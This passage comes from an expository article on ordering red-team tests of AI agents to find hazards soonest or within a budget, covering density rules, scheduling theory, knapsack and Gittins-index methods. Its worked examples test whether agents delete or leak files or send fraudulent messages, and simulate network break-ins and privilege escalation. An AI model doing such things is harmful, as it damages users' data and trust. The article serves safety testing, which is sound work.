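Once the team has run M without success, the remaining probes form a smaller problem of the same type, so the argument applies again. The argument requires every probe to have a positive cost, but not a positive chance of discovery, so it covers a survey that can't expose anything by itself. Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh show in *On Submodular Search and Machine Scheduling* that if several initial sets tie for the highest density, every optimal schedule starts by completing the largest of them.

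The same scheme covers probes that can miss, because Kadane and Simon treat a second look in a place as a separate probe that has to follow the first. When each look in a place is worth less per hour than the one before, every package consists of a single look, and the theorem reduces to Blackwell and Black's rule. But a long set-up can make the second look worth more per hour than the first, and the two then form a package. For example, if the first look takes three hours for a 10% chance and the second takes one hour for 8%, the package is worth 4.5 percentage points per hour.

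Kadane and Simon also conclude from the theorem that the strategy stays optimal if someone removes a gate that makes a later package wait for an earlier one, so removing such a gate saves no time. In the example, finding a way to run B2 without B1 would not shorten the average search. But if the team could run the A probes in any order, the best average would fall from 6.96 to 5.58 hours, because the team could begin with A3 and leave A1 until last.

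### Merging probes on a tree

Factory planners face an equivalent problem, in which a probe is a job, its cost is a processing time and its chance of discovery is a weight. The planner wants to minimise the sum of wⱼCⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of job j and Cⱼ is its completion time. With one machine and precedence constraints, this is written 1|prec|ΣwⱼCⱼ in standard notation. Smith's rule ranks unconstrained jobs by weight divided by processing time. In 1975 Sidney extended it to jobs with prerequisites by repeatedly choosing the densest initial set, the same method used here. The resulting blocks are now called a *Sidney decomposition*, and in the example they are {A1, A2, A3}, {B1}, {C} and {B2}.

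When each probe has at most one direct prerequisite, the gates form one or more trees, and there is no need to list initial sets. *Optimal task sequencing with precedence constraints* (Garey, 1973) introduced a merging procedure for such cases. Garey proved that it works for independent hazards, and Kadane and Simon showed that it also works for a single hazard. The procedure starts from a probe whose direct successors have no successors of their own, and compares that probe with its densest successor. If the successor is at least as dense, the two merge into one compound probe. If it is less dense, the procedure removes the gate between them, and the successor waits only for whatever the first probe waits for. On the six probes, the procedure runs as follows.

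1. A2 opens only A3. A3 offers 30 points per hour and A2 offers 10, so they merge into a two-hour probe with a 40% chance, worth 20 points per hour.
2. A1 now opens only this compound probe. At 1 point per hour A1 is less dense, so they merge into a four-hour probe with a 42% chance, worth 10.5.
3. B1 opens only B2. B2 is worth less than B1, so the gate goes. This is safe because B2 will come after B1 anyway once the team sorts by density.
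4. No gates remain. Sorting gives the A package at 10.5, B1 at 8, C at 6 and B2 at 2.

The merging step works because running an unrelated probe between A2 and A3 never helps. If the probe is less dense than A3, moving it after A3 shortens the average. If it is at least as dense as A3, it is also denser than A2, so moving it before A2 doesn't lengthen the average.

When several tests depend on the same survey, the order constraints form a branching tree. Suppose that a two-hour survey of an agent's permissions can't expose a hazard itself but must come before three one-hour tests, which cover deleting files (15% chance of exposing a hazard), sharing them with outsiders (10%) and renaming them (1%). Merging the survey with the deletion test gives a package with a density of 5 percentage points per hour, and adding the sharing test raises that to 6.25. The renaming test has a density of only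 1 point per hour, so it stays out of the package and is scheduled separately by its own density. Having run the survey is therefore not enough reason to run every test that depends on it.

Geiger and Barnett's version is easier to do by hand. They look for the densest probe anywhere on the list. If it has a prerequisite, they merge the two; otherwise they schedule it next. On a tree without success gates, this gives the same schedule as Garey's procedure, apart from ties.

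### When merging is not enough

Garey's procedure can fail to finish when a probe has several prerequisites and some of them also open other probes. Suppose a team surveys an agent's access to files and, separately, its access to email. A test of whether the agent will email a confidential file needs both surveys, while a test of whether it will send fraudulent messages needs only the email survey. *Elements of Scheduling* (2020), a textbook edited by Lenstra and Shmoys, gives this pattern of four jobs as the smallest that is not *series-parallel*. One can build a series-parallel arrangement by repeatedly combining two groups, where either no gates connect them or every member of one must come before every member of the other. Chains and trees are special cases. The textbook also describes a more general merging method that finds an optimal order for any series-parallel arrangement about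 as fast as a computer can sort the list.

The book also gives an efficient method for a larger class of gates, which includes the four-job pattern. In this class, the jobs can be ranked in two ways so that one job must precede another exactly when it is ahead in both rankings. But the problem for gates in general is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method whose running time stays manageable on every long list, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The proof uses jobs that take an hour each and others that take no time but must wait for two particular hour-long jobs. The difficulty is in ordering the hour-long jobs so that the right pairs are finished early. A red team whose tests each need two surveys has much the same difficulty.

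Finding the densest initial set is still easy in the general case. Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh describe a method that uses a density value to weigh a set's testing time against its chance of finding a fault.

1. Start with the density of the whole list, which in the example is 70 points in 11 hours, or 6.36 per hour.
2. Charge that price for every hour and find the initial set with the largest surplus. Here it is the A probes with B1, whose 50 points exceed the price of five hours by 18.2.
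3. Use the density of that set, 10 points per hour, as the new price, and search again within the set. Now the A probes alone have the largest surplus, at 2 points.
4. At their density of 10.5, no initial set has a surplus, so the A probes are the densest.

A computer can quickly find the set with the largest surplus by solving a standard network-flow problem. Finding the best order inside a block is harder, and the theorem doesn't specify it. In the example, each block allows only one order, so this problem didn't arise. For blocks of moderate size, brute force is enough. Working through the subsets of a block of n probes takes about n×2ⁿ steps, or about 21 million for 20 probes.

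If a block is too large for that, the team can run it in any permitted order and do at most twice as badly as the best order. Suppose the hazard is in the block with chance P and the block takes C hours to run. Draw a graph of the chance that the hazard is in this block and not yet found. The graph starts at P and falls to zero after C hours, and the area under it is the block's contribution to the average time, leaving aside the wait before the block begins. No initial part of the block is denser than the whole, so the graph never dips below the straight line from P to zero, and the area is at least PC/2. The area is at most PC, the value it would have if every discovery came at the end, and this is twice the lower limit. For the A probes, the limits are 0.84 and 1.68 hours, and the actual contribution is 1.54 hours.

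The same bound holds for the complete schedule, as long as it runs the blocks in order of density. The myopic rule has no such guarantee. Suppose the team must run a one-hour survey with no chance of discovery before a one-hour test with a 90% chance, and also has 100 one-hour tests with a 0.1% chance each. Under the myopic rule, the team runs those 100 tests first and takes 97 hours on average to make the discovery. If it starts with the survey, it takes 7. With more tests that each have an even lower chance, the ratio between these two times can grow without limit.

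Pisaruk found the first method guaranteed to stay within a factor of 2 of the best schedule in 1992, according to *Simple Approximation Algorithms for Minimizing the Total Weighted Completion Time* (2023). The same paper proves that a suitably weighted round-robin, which keeps alternating between all the available jobs, has the same guarantee. Researchers have not found a method with a better guarantee for gates in general. Fokkink, Lidbetter and Végh cite a proof that none exists if a strengthened form of the Unique Games Conjecture, an unproved assumption about which problems are hard, is true. These results concern worst cases, and a particular schedule may be much closer to the best than a factor of 2.

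Their own theorem covers more than gates. It applies whenever adding a probe to a larger set never takes more extra effort than adding it to a smaller one, as happens when probes share a set-up. They also prove guarantees better than 2 when the effort for a set of probes is close to the sum of the efforts for each probe alone. Those better guarantees don't help a gated red team. The effort for a gated probe already includes its prerequisite, so adding the prerequisite to the set takes no extra effort. By the paper's measure, even one such gate puts the efforts as far as possible from adding up.

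### More than one way in

So far, a gated probe has needed all of its prerequisites. In *expanding search*, which Alpern and Lidbetter introduced in 2013, the searcher can reach a new place from any one of its neighbours. The searcher starts at one point of a network, and each step adds a connection from a place already reached to a new one. Moving between places already reached is assumed to take no time. Mining works roughly like this, because digging a new tunnel takes far longer than walking through an old one. The same model fits a red team that can reach an agent's database through either a plug-in or the command line.

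Starting with the densest set is optimal if the network is a tree, where there is only one way to each place, but it may not be optimal if there are alternative routes. Suppose a hazard has a 70% chance of being in X and a 30% chance of being in Y. The testers can write a special script to test X, which takes 9 hours. Or they can spend 5 hours on a general test harness, after which X takes 5 more hours and Y takes 3. The harness exposes nothing by itself. The densest start is the script, at 7.8 percentage points per hour, compared with 7.7 for the harness and both tests. But Y needs the harness anyway, so starting with the script takes 0.7×9 + 0.3×17 = 11.4 hours on average. Building the harness, then testing X and then Y, takes 0.7×10 + 0.3×13 = 10.9 hours.

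The proof that the densest set goes first assumed that a probe takes the same time wherever it comes in the schedule. Here X takes 9 hours at the start but 5 once the harness exists, and the hours spent on the script do not reduce the work needed to reach Y.

Hermans, Leus and Matuschke (2019) show in *Exact and approximation algorithms for the expanding search problem* that always taking the densest available set gives an average search time at most four times the best possible. Finding that set is NP-hard on a general network, but their algorithm finds one at least half as dense, which guarantees an average at most eight times the best. It did much better than this in practice. They also tried improving a schedule by exchanging one connection at a time, which reached the optimum in about 80% of their test cases and was never more than 2.15% above it in the rest.

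Griesbach, Hommelsheim and colleagues (2023) later improved the guarantee to about 5.44, twice the mathematical constant e, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for the Expanding Search Problem*. They compute short trees that reach more and more of the total probability, then explore a series of them whose lengths grow exponentially. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the optimum on every network.

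The figure of 5.44 was still the best known in July 2026, when *Approximation Algorithms for Discounted Graph Search with Norm Objectives* (Griesbach, Hommelsheim and Klimm, 2026) used a model in which every repeat trip along a connection takes a fixed fraction of the effort of the first trip. This seems closer to red-teaming than assuming that returning takes no effort, since testers who come back to an earlier set-up often have to restore accounts and data. The paper's guarantee changes smoothly with the fraction, from 5.44 when returning takes no effort to 3.59 when it takes as much as the first trip, but the paper covers only the case in which all places are equally likely.

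### Probes that overlap

Both of Kadane and Simon's cases leave out a common situation in red-teaming, where several probes could expose the same hazard. The probes' chances of finding it then can't be added together, because a second probe may only repeat what the first has ruled out. Szyfelbein and Dereniowski (2026) study such tests in *Precedence-Constrained Decision Trees and Coverings*. In their covering problem, each test covers some of the possibilities on a list, the tests have prerequisites, and the aim can be to cover the possibilities as early as possible on average.

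Without prerequisites, always choosing the test that covers the most new possibilities stays within four times the best average. With prerequisites, the natural equivalent is to choose the initial set of tests that covers the most new possibilities per test. But finding this set is also hard, and the best guaranteed factor grows roughly with the square root of the number of tests. For 100 tests it is at least 10, compared with 2 when the tests do not overlap. Szyfelbein and Dereniowski also show that, under an unproved but widely used assumption, no fast method can guarantee a factor that stays fixed as the number of tests grows. When the prerequisites form trees, the guarantees worsen only as a power of a logarithm.

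Red teams therefore have a practical reason to divide the search space so that probes overlap as little as possible, as the designers of the cryptography-testing system Chai did. Merging similar attacks may hide some differences between them, but it lets the team add the probes' probabilities and use the density rule.

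## Finding a hazard soonest versus finding the most within a fixed budget

The density rule minimises the average time until a discovery. A team with a fixed release date may care more about its chance of having found a hazard by that date. *Provable Methods for Searching with an Imperfect Sensor* (Chakraborty, Kasthurirangan and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the two basic measures of a good search. In Koopman's problem, where effort is divisible and has diminishing returns, one plan is uniformly optimal, meaning best at every budget, so the searcher doesn't have to choose between the two goals. With gates, the two goals can require different schedules.

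### The smallest case

Suppose three probes, X, Y and Z, each take an hour. X can't find the hazard, but it has to be run before Y, which has a 50% chance of finding it. Z has a 10% chance and no prerequisites. A team with one hour should run Z, while a team with two hours should run X and then Y. No schedule is best for both budgets, because starting with Z gives only a 10% chance of finding the hazard within two hours, and starting with X gives no chance of finding it within one.

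The two goals conflict only because of the gate. If the team could run Y straight away, the order Y, Z, X would be best at every whole hour. With the gate, the density rule gives the order X, Y, Z, which takes 2.5 hours on average, compared with 2.8 for starting with Z.

Kadane (1967), in *The Role of the Neyman-Pearson Lemma In the Theory of Discrete Search*, points out that the solution to the fixed-budget problem is a set of probes, since their order doesn't affect the final chance of success, while the solution to finding a hazard soonest is a sequence. A single sequence can be best at every budget only if the best set for each budget contains the best sets for all smaller ones. That condition fails here because the set {X, Y} doesn't contain Z.

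### Two reasons for falling short

In the six-probe example, the density order was A1, A2, A3, B1, C, B2. The table compares this order with the best set for each budget.

| Hours | Best set | Chance of discovery | Density order | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | 8% | 0% | 8 |
| 2 | C | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 3 | B1, C | 20% | 12% | 8 |
| 4 | A1, A2, A3 | 42% | 42% | 0 |
| 5 | A1, A2, A3, B1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
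| 6 | A1, A2, A3, C | 54% | 50% | 4 |
| 7 | A1, A2, A3, B1, C | 62% | 62% | 0 |

Nothing improves between hour 7 and hour 11, when B2 can also be finished. Each shortfall lasts an hour, so together they add 0.30 hours to the average search. The density order averages 6.96 hours, while a schedule that matched the best set at every budget would average 6.66. No real schedule can reach that ideal, but the density order comes within 18 minutes of it on average, despite doing badly at some budgets.

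The shortfall at six hours arises because the team can't split probes, not because of the gates. After the A probes the team has two hours left, and it can either run B1 and leave an hour unused or run C and fill both hours. If it could stop C halfway and keep half of C's chance, the density order would reach 56% at six hours and no other plan could beat it. The first three shortfalls come from the gates and would remain even if the team could split every probe. After two hours, for example, the density order would still have 2%, while B1 and half of C would give 14%.

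Kadane had already found the loss from indivisible probes in searches without gates. Ranking looks by chance per unit of cost solves the fixed-budget problem exactly if the searcher can make a partial last look, or if the budget runs out just as a look in the ranking ends. Otherwise the searcher has a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. *An Allocation Problem with Applications to Operations Research and Statistics* similarly shows that Koopman's equal-rate condition is still sufficient, but no longer necessary, when effort comes in separate pieces. The best six-hour set doesn't meet the condition, since it omits B1 at 8 points per hour and includes C at 6.

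### Budgets at which the density order is still best

The density order has no shortfall at 4, 5, 7 or 11 hours, exactly the times when it finishes a block of the Sidney decomposition. This is true in general.

A five-hour budget runs out just as the team finishes the A block and B1. Any rival plan that fits into five hours must leave out some of these probes.

- By the proof that the densest set goes first, whatever it leaves out of a block is at least as dense as the block itself. The omitted probes are therefore worth at least 8 points per hour, the density of B1.
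- Whatever it adds from later blocks is worth at most 6 points per hour, the density of C. Anything denser would have formed an earlier block.

The rival plan can't do better than the original, because it has no more hours and it swaps time that yields at least 8 points per hour for time that yields at most 6.

The same argument limits the shortfall at other budgets. If time runs out partway through a block, the best plan can beat the completed blocks by at most that block's density times the hours left over. At six hours, the limit is 50% plus 6 points for the one hour left over, or 56%. The shortfall is therefore always smaller than the interrupted block's total chance. It is small if the list consists of many small blocks, but it can be large if one long package holds most of the chance and the deadline comes before its end.

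### A knapsack with prerequisites

To find the best set for a given budget, let xᵢ be 1 if the team runs probe i and 0 if it doesn't. Probe i has chance pᵢ and takes cᵢ hours. The problem is to maximise

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ T, with xⱼ ≤ xᵢ whenever probe j needs probe i. Operations researchers call this the *precedence-constrained knapsack problem*. *Fortifying Distribution Network Nodes Subject to Network-Based Disruptions* (2025) uses it to decide which parts of a distribution network to protect.

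The formula assumes a single hazard, so the chances of finding it in different places add up. If each place may independently hold a hazard, the team wants to minimise the chance that every probe fails, which is the product of the terms 1 − pᵢ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the team can solve the same problem with −ln(1 − pᵢ) in place of pᵢ.

With arbitrary gates, this problem is much harder to approximate than minimising average time, for which a fast method can always get within a factor of 2. *Approximations and Hardness of Covering and Packing Partially Ordered Items* (Doron-Arad, Kortsarz and colleagues, 2024) shows that, when every item takes up the same amount of space, the problem is as hard to approximate as choosing k points that include every member of as many given groups as possible. A red team faces much the same choice when it has time for k surveys and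 each test needs a different combination of them.

If the Small Set Expansion Hypothesis, a standard conjecture, and a weaker assumption are both true, no fast method can guarantee a result within a factor of n^0.99 of the best for n probes. A team can get within a factor of n by running the probe most likely to find a hazard among those that fit in the budget with their prerequisites, so no fast method can guarantee much better. This limit holds even when each probe has at most two direct prerequisites and is a direct prerequisite for at most two others.

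The problem is far easier on trees. *Linear Pseudo-Polynomial Factor Algorithm for Automaton Constrained Tree Knapsack Problem* (Kumabe, Maehara and Sin'ya, 2018) describes a method that goes back to Johnson and Niemi (1983). The number of steps is proportional to the number of probes times the number of hours. The method keeps a row with the best chance for each budget and updates it as it considers more probes. On the six-probe example, it can start with C, then allow the B probes, then the A probes.

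| Probes allowed | 1 h | 2 h | 3 h | 4 h | 5 h | 6 h | 7 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| C and B | 8% | 12% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 28% |
| C, B and A | 8% | 12% | 20% | 42% | 50% | 54% | 62% |

Each entry in the last row comes from the row above. With six hours, the team has four options:

- run no A probes, for 20%;
- run A1 and spend the other four hours on B and C, for 2 + 20 = 22%;
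- run A1 and A2 and spend three hours on B and C, for 12 + 20 = 32%;
- run all three and spend two hours on B and C, for 42 + 12 = 54%.

When a probe opens several branches, the method updates the row for one branch after another, and if it skips a probe, it also skips everything behind it. With 50 probes and a budget of 200 hours, it fills in about 10,000 entries, which takes a computer no noticeable time. The finished row gives the best chance of finding a hazard at every budget, and therefore how much each extra hour would raise that chance.

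### Putting a price on hours

Another method works for any arrangement of gates but can't solve the problem for every budget. It replaces the limit on hours with a penalty for each hour, as in the method for finding the densest initial set. Finding the initial set with the largest surplus at a given penalty is known as the *maximum closure problem*.

At a rate of 7 points per hour, A3 has a surplus of 23, A2 of 3 and B1 of 1. A1, C and B2 have deficits of 12, 2 and 20. A computer can represent the problem as a network of pipes. A source feeds each probe that has a surplus through a pipe as wide as that surplus, and each probe with a deficit feeds a drain through a pipe as wide as that deficit. A pipe of unlimited width runs from each probe to its prerequisite. The computer then finds the cut with the smallest total width that separates the source from the drain. Here it cuts the pipe from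 A1 to the drain, which has a width of 12, because the pipes from the source to A2 and A3 have a combined width of 26. The A probes and B1 are still connected to the source, and they form the best set at this rate.

Open-pit mines pose the same problem on a much larger scale. Planners divide the ground into blocks, and miners can dig out a block only after removing those above it, at a slope that keeps the walls stable. Morales, Nelis and Amaya (2024), in *An efficient method for optimizing nested open pits with operational bottom space*, explain that the most profitable pit is a maximum closure, and that raising the value of the blocks never removes one from the best pit. Planners therefore solve the problem at a series of metal prices and get nested pits, which guide the order of digging. Jélvez, Morales and Askari-Nasab, in *A new model for automated pushback selection*, also describe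 a variant, published by Vallet in 1976, in which planners apply the density rule by looking at each stage for the pit with the highest ratio of revenue to volume.

The whole series of pits doesn't take much longer to compute than a single pit. According to *An Algorithmic Theory of Dependent Regularizers, Part 1* (2013), Gallo and colleagues showed in 1989 that a computer can solve such a network for a sequence of prices in about the time it needs for one price.

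This method has a drawback that mine planners call the *gap problem*: a small change in price can make the pit jump in size, and sometimes no price produces a pit of the size they want. In the six-probe example, the team runs nothing when the price is above 10.5 points per hour. It adds the A probes when the price falls to 10.5, B1 at 8, C at 6 and B2 at 2. These additions bring the total to 4, 5, 7 and 11 hours, so the method can't use any other budget in full.

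*The Parametric Closure Problem* (Eppstein, 2015) treats each permitted set as a point whose coordinates are its two totals, which here are hours and chance of discovery. Choosing the set with the highest chance of discovery minus a fixed penalty per hour can select only the corners of the outer boundary around these points. The best six-hour set, at 54%, lies below the straight line from 50% at five hours to 62% at seven, so no hourly penalty selects it.

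Even so, the sets that the method does find are reliable, because Everett proved in 1963 that a plan that is best for some Lagrange multiplier (a fixed penalty per unit of resource) is also the best plan for the amount of resources it uses. *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming* (Brooks and Geoffrion, 1966) explains this result and adds that in many practical problems no multiplier gives a plan that uses exactly the available budget.

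For budgets in the gaps, a team can give the knapsack formula to an integer-programming solver. Results from mine scheduling, a similar problem, are encouraging. *A New LP Algorithm for Precedence Constrained Production* reports that mine schedules typically have 10,000 to 10 million units, and that allowing fractional decisions often changes the optimum very little in practice. *An Efficient Algorithm for the LP Relaxation of the Maximal Closure Problem* (2013) solves the fractional version with one capacity limit in under a minute for mines with hundreds of thousands of blocks. A red team's list is tiny by comparison, so the worst-case results probably matter little unless its gates are unusually complex.

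### Giving up on one system to start another

A team with a large budget and many systems to test may find more hazards in total by abandoning a system before finishing its list. Perrault, Perchet and Valko (2018) study this problem with examination gates in *Finding the Bandit in a Graph*. In their model, each system hides one object, and the searcher can drop a system at any time and start on a fresh one with the same probabilities.

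In their simplest example, each system contains one object, which is equally likely to be in either of two places. One place costs ε to search and the other costs 1. Searching the cheap place and then, if necessary, the expensive one costs ε + ½ on average per object found. Searching only the cheap place costs ε per system and succeeds half the time, so each object found costs 2ε on average, which is lower whenever ε is less than ½. If ε is 0.1, a budget of 60 finds about 300 objects this way, instead of about 100.

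In general, the best plan minimises the ratio of expected cost per system to the chance of success per system. Perrault and colleagues call the minimum ratio J* and prove that the maximum number of discoveries with a large budget B is about B/J*. They also prove that the best plan is always the beginning of a schedule that minimises average search time, so the searcher only needs to work out that schedule and choose where to stop.

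Their model assumes that every system contains an object. Chakraborty and colleagues point out that a search model can allow for an absent target by adding an imaginary, faraway place that stands for "not here". With that change, the six-probe example gives the following figures for a team with many similar systems.

| Stop after | Expected hours per system | Chance of discovery | Hours per discovery |
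|---|---|---|---|
| A3 | 3.86 | 42% | 9.19 |
| B1 | 4.44 | 50% | 8.88 |
| C | 5.44 | 62% | 8.77 |
| B2 | 6.96 | 70% | 9.94 |

The team should skip B2 and move on to the next system. In 700 hours, it would then make about 80 discoveries, compared with 70 if it always finished the list. The team can treat set-up as a first probe with no chance of discovery. If set-up takes more than about 6.3 hours per system, running B2 becomes worthwhile.

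A serious weakness of this approach for safety testing is that the team never runs B2 on any system, so it will miss every hazard that only B2 can reveal. The calculation also assumes that the systems are independent. Ten agents built on the same language model are likely to share hazards, so the team may learn very little from the tenth discovery.

### Several testers and a deadline

Extra testers can help with a deadline, but gates limit how much. The A probes take four hours because each has to wait for the one before, so no number of testers can finish A3 within three hours. With two testers, one can run the A probes while the other runs B1 and C. After four hours they have a 62% chance of success, compared with 42% for one tester. A third tester adds nothing by then, because B1 and B2 together take five hours.

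Working in parallel also uses more labour. Suppose the second tester goes on to B2 after C, and both stop as soon as either finds the hazard. The average elapsed time falls from 6.96 to 4.64 hours, but the average work rises from 6.96 to 8.14 tester-hours. A single tester would have found the hazard and stopped before doing some of that work.

*Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for tests that each take one time slot. If the aim is to keep expected costs low, the only reason to run tests at the same time is to meet the deadline. The paper also proves that choosing which tests to run together is NP-hard, even with two time slots and no gates.

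Ranking tests by cost and chance of finding a fault can produce a very poor schedule here. In an example based on theirs, two testers have two time slots for three tests of independent components, and must complete all three unless they find a fault.

- One test costs £1 and has a 99% chance of finding a fault.
- Another is free and has a 1% chance.
- The last costs £100 and has a 1% chance.

The free test has the best ratio, so a team that ranks by ratio runs it alone in the first slot and must then run the other two together, for an expected cost of £99.99. Running the £1 test first and the other two afterwards costs £2 on average. Agnetis and colleagues found that starting with a reasonable schedule and repeatedly swapping pairs of tests came very close to the optimum in their experiments, although this method has no worst-case guarantee. They also show how to add gates to an exact formulation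 of the problem.

The problem is even harder when tests overlap. *Min-Sum Set Cover on Parallel Machines* (2026) guarantees an average within a factor of 6.33 of the best for identical machines without gates. Its version with gates has to count idle time, because a tester may have to wait for someone else to finish a survey.

### Planning for a firm budget or an uncertain one

If the budget is firm, the team should choose the best set of probes for that budget and run them in density order. The order doesn't affect the final chance of success, but density order finds the hazard sooner on average. With six hours, the team would run the A probes and then C. The team should also check nearby budgets before settling on a plan. A seventh hour raises the chance of success from 54% to 62%, but the next three hours add nothing.

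A plan that fills the budget exactly also depends on accurate time estimates. If the team has four hours and the A probes overrun slightly, it runs out of time for A3 and its chance of finding the hazard falls from 42% to 12%. Some spare time before the deadline is useful when the most promising probe comes last.

If the budget may be cut at an unknown time, the full density order is a good default. When all cut-offs up to the full length of the list are equally likely, the schedule with the shortest average search also has the highest average chance of success. A team with more definite information can do better. Suppose it has six hours but may lose the last three. Planning for six hours gives a 12% chance of success if the cut comes and 54% if it doesn't. Starting with B1 and C, then running A1 and A2, gives 20% with the cut and 32% without it. The team should plan for the full six hours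 unless it thinks the cut is more than about 73% likely.

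## Tests that open only when an earlier test succeeds

The density rule counts the hours of every probe in a package. This is correct for an examination gate, because the team can always go on to the next probe. Behind a success gate, the team may never run the later probes, so the rule ranks the package too low by counting their hours in full.

### A two-stage attack

Suppose that testers have two ways of looking for a hazard.

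- X1 is a one-hour attempt to break into a simulated network. It exposes no hazard by itself and works half the time. If it works, it opens X2, a four-hour test that finds a hazard with probability 0.8.
- Y is a two-hour test with no prerequisites. It finds a different hazard with probability 0.2, independently of what happens in X.

The testers stop when they find a hazard or have nothing left to run. They reach X2 only half the time, so the X branch takes 1 + 0.5×4 = 3 hours on average. It finds a hazard with probability 0.5×0.8 = 0.4, or 13.3 percentage points per hour, compared with 10 for Y.

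Starting with X takes 3 + 0.6×2 = 4.2 hours on average, and starting with Y takes 2 + 0.8×3 = 4.4 hours. A team that counted the full time of both stages of X would divide 0.4 by 5, get 8 percentage points per hour, and wrongly start with Y. The myopic rule also starts with Y, because X1 can't find anything by itself.

The exchange argument for separate looks also applies to whole branches if we use each branch's average hours instead of a look's fixed hours. The only drawback of running branch X first is that it delays branch Y, by one hour half the time and five hours otherwise.

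The error grows with the number of stages. Suppose an attack has ten one-hour stages that each work 80% of the time, and success at the last one exposes a hazard. The testers complete all ten stages 10.7% of the time, but they spend only about 4.5 hours on average, because most attempts end early. Dividing the chance of exposing the hazard by the average time spent gives 2.4 percentage points per hour. Dividing by the full ten hours would give 1.1.

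### The Gittins index

Testers can also give up on a branch that is still open, and the ratio depends on when they plan to do so. The *Gittins index* of a branch is the highest ratio they can get:

index = maximum of (chance of discovery before stopping) ÷ (expected hours before stopping).

The maximum is over all stopping rules that include at least one probe. A rule can use every result so far in that branch. For X, stopping after X1 gives 0/1, and continuing whenever X1 works gives 0.4/3, so the index is 13.3 points per hour.

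Stopping rules matter more when some successes are better than others. Suppose X1 yields an administrator's account with probability 0.25, an ordinary user's account with probability 0.25, and otherwise nothing. X2 still takes four hours, but it finds a hazard with probability 0.9 from the administrator's account and 0.3 from the user's account.

- Continuing with either account gives a 30% chance in 3 hours, or 10 points per hour.
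- Continuing only with the administrator's account gives a 22.5% chance in 2 hours, or 11.3 points per hour.

The index is therefore 11.3, and the testers start with X1. If they get the administrator's account, X2 offers 22.5 points per hour and they run it at once. If they get the user's account, X2 offers only 7.5, so they run Y first and come back to X2 if Y finds nothing. This takes 4.35 hours on average, while finishing X before starting Y, or the reverse, takes 4.4. The testers can recalculate the branch's index after each result and continue with whichever branch has the highest index, so they don't need to plan for every outcome in advance.

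The index is named after John Gittins, who worked with Jones on the *multi-armed bandit problem*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses which of several slot machines to play. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, repeat a story in which a colleague asked a well-known researcher what he would say if told the problem had been solved. In the story, he replied that it was not the kind of problem that could have a solution.

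Their general theorem concerns a set of independent Markov chains, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their present state. At each step the decision-maker moves one chain forward while the others stay as they are. A policy is optimal if and only if it always moves a chain with the highest index. A branch of tests is such a chain if its state records which stages have worked and what the testers have learned there. A failed entry is a state from which no discovery can follow.

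Scully and Terenin define the index by comparing a chain with an alternative whose value is certain. A red team can instead compare a branch with a minimum gain in the chance of discovery per hour. X takes three hours on average, so a minimum of 13.3 percentage points per hour would require 40 points in total, which equals X's chance of discovery. The index is therefore the minimum at which a branch just breaks even. It also tells the team when to quit. If the team thinks a discovery is worth eight hours of work, each hour has to add at least 12.5 points. X meets that standard and Y doesn't, so the team should run X and then stop, whatever the result.

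### Trying the entrance again

If X1 fails, the testers may be able to try again. If they know that every attempt works half the time, a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. The index stays at 13.3, so they should keep trying X1 until it succeeds before they start Y.

More often they are unsure how easy the entrance is. Suppose they start by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. By Bayes' rule, after k failures in a row, the next attempt has a 1/(k + 2) chance of succeeding.

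| Failed attempts so far | Chance that the next one works | Chance of discovery | Expected hours | Points per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 3.00 | 13.3 |
| 1 | 33% | 26.7% | 2.33 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 25% | 20% | 2.00 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 20% | 16% | 1.80 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 17% | 13.3% | 1.67 | 8.0 |

After two failures, a third attempt is exactly as good as running Y. After three, the testers should run Y and return to the entrance only if Y finds nothing. If they value a discovery at 12 hours of work, each hour has to add at least 8.3 percentage points to the chance of a discovery, so they give up after the fourth failure. The table also shows that X belongs ahead of Y as long as the entry attempt has more than a one-in-four chance of success, so the first estimate only has to be accurate enough to establish that. Measured pass rates for each stage would replace the guess about the entrance.

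Each attempt here is worth less than the one before, so the best way to decide when to stop is to consider only the next attempt. With a long set-up, looking one attempt ahead is no longer enough, as is also the case under the density rule. If the first attempt takes three hours and each later attempt takes one hour, a single attempt yields 8.0 points per hour, while a plan that allows up to four attempts yields 8.8.

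### Folding a tree of tests

When an entry opens several tests, they no longer form a single chain, because the testers must choose which to run next. In *Index policies for stochastic search in a forest*, Denardo, Rothblum and Van der Heyden (2004) solved this problem for research projects. Each activity has a cost and a chance of success, and it becomes available only if everything before it on its path has succeeded. The project succeeds if one path works from beginning to end. They showed that each activity has an index, and that the best policy is to attempt the activity with the highest index and stop when none is positive.

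Sethuraman and Tsitsiklis (2007) gave a shorter proof for a broader model in *Stochastic Search in a Forest Revisited*. In their model, any stage may end the search, and a success may open only some of the stages after it. Their method has three steps when applied to red-teaming.

1. Find the probe with the highest chance of discovery per hour anywhere on the list, including probes that are still locked. The testers should run it as soon as it opens.
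2. Fold it into the probe that opens it. If running the earlier probe opens the later one with probability q, add q times the later probe's chance of discovery to the earlier one's, and do the same with the hours.
3. Repeat with the shorter list.

This is close to the merging procedure for examination gates, except that q weights both the chance and the hours.

Suppose we must decide whether to run Y first or start on a small tree of tests. The tree begins with E, a one-hour entry attempt that succeeds with probability 0.6. If E succeeds, it opens F, a two-hour test that finds a hazard with probability 0.3, and G, a one-hour attempt to gain administrator rights that succeeds with probability 0.5. If G succeeds, it opens H, a three-hour test that finds a hazard with probability 0.8. The results are independent.

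- H is the best probe on the list, at 26.7 points per hour. Folding it into G gives a 40% chance in 2.5 hours, or 16 points per hour.
- G now ranks first. Folding it into E gives a 24% chance in 2.5 hours, or 9.6 points per hour.
- F is next, at 15. The testers reach it if E works and the G branch finds nothing, which has a probability of 0.6×0.6 = 0.36. Folding F in as well gives a 34.8% chance in 3.22 hours, or 10.8 points per hour.

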